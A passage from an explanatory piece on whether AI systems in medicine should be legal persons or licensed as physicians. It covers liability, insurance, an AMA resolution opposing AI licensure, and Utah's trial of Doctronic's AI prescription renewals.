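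Bankruptcy wouldn't deter an AI system either. A developer could place a risky product in a legal person with very little money and keep the profits elsewhere. Supporters of legal personhood for AI can point out that companies are legal persons too, and that the law could require a minimum amount of insurance. But the patient's protection would then come from the insurance, which a legislature could require developers to carry without making the software a legal person.

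The AMA opposes a related idea, licensing AI to practise medicine. A resolution submitted in March 2026 called for the association to draft model laws declaring that AI will not replace a physician in prescribing or managing care (AMA, 2026). The proposed laws would also stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* has since described a new policy that AI can't be licensed as one. Licensing software to practise medicine wouldn't give it money of its own or let a patient sue it.

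Utah is letting Doctronic test AI prescription renewals, although a 2024 law forbids the state to recognise AI as a legal person. If a renewal injures someone, the defendant will therefore be a company or a clinician, and Doctronic has insurance.
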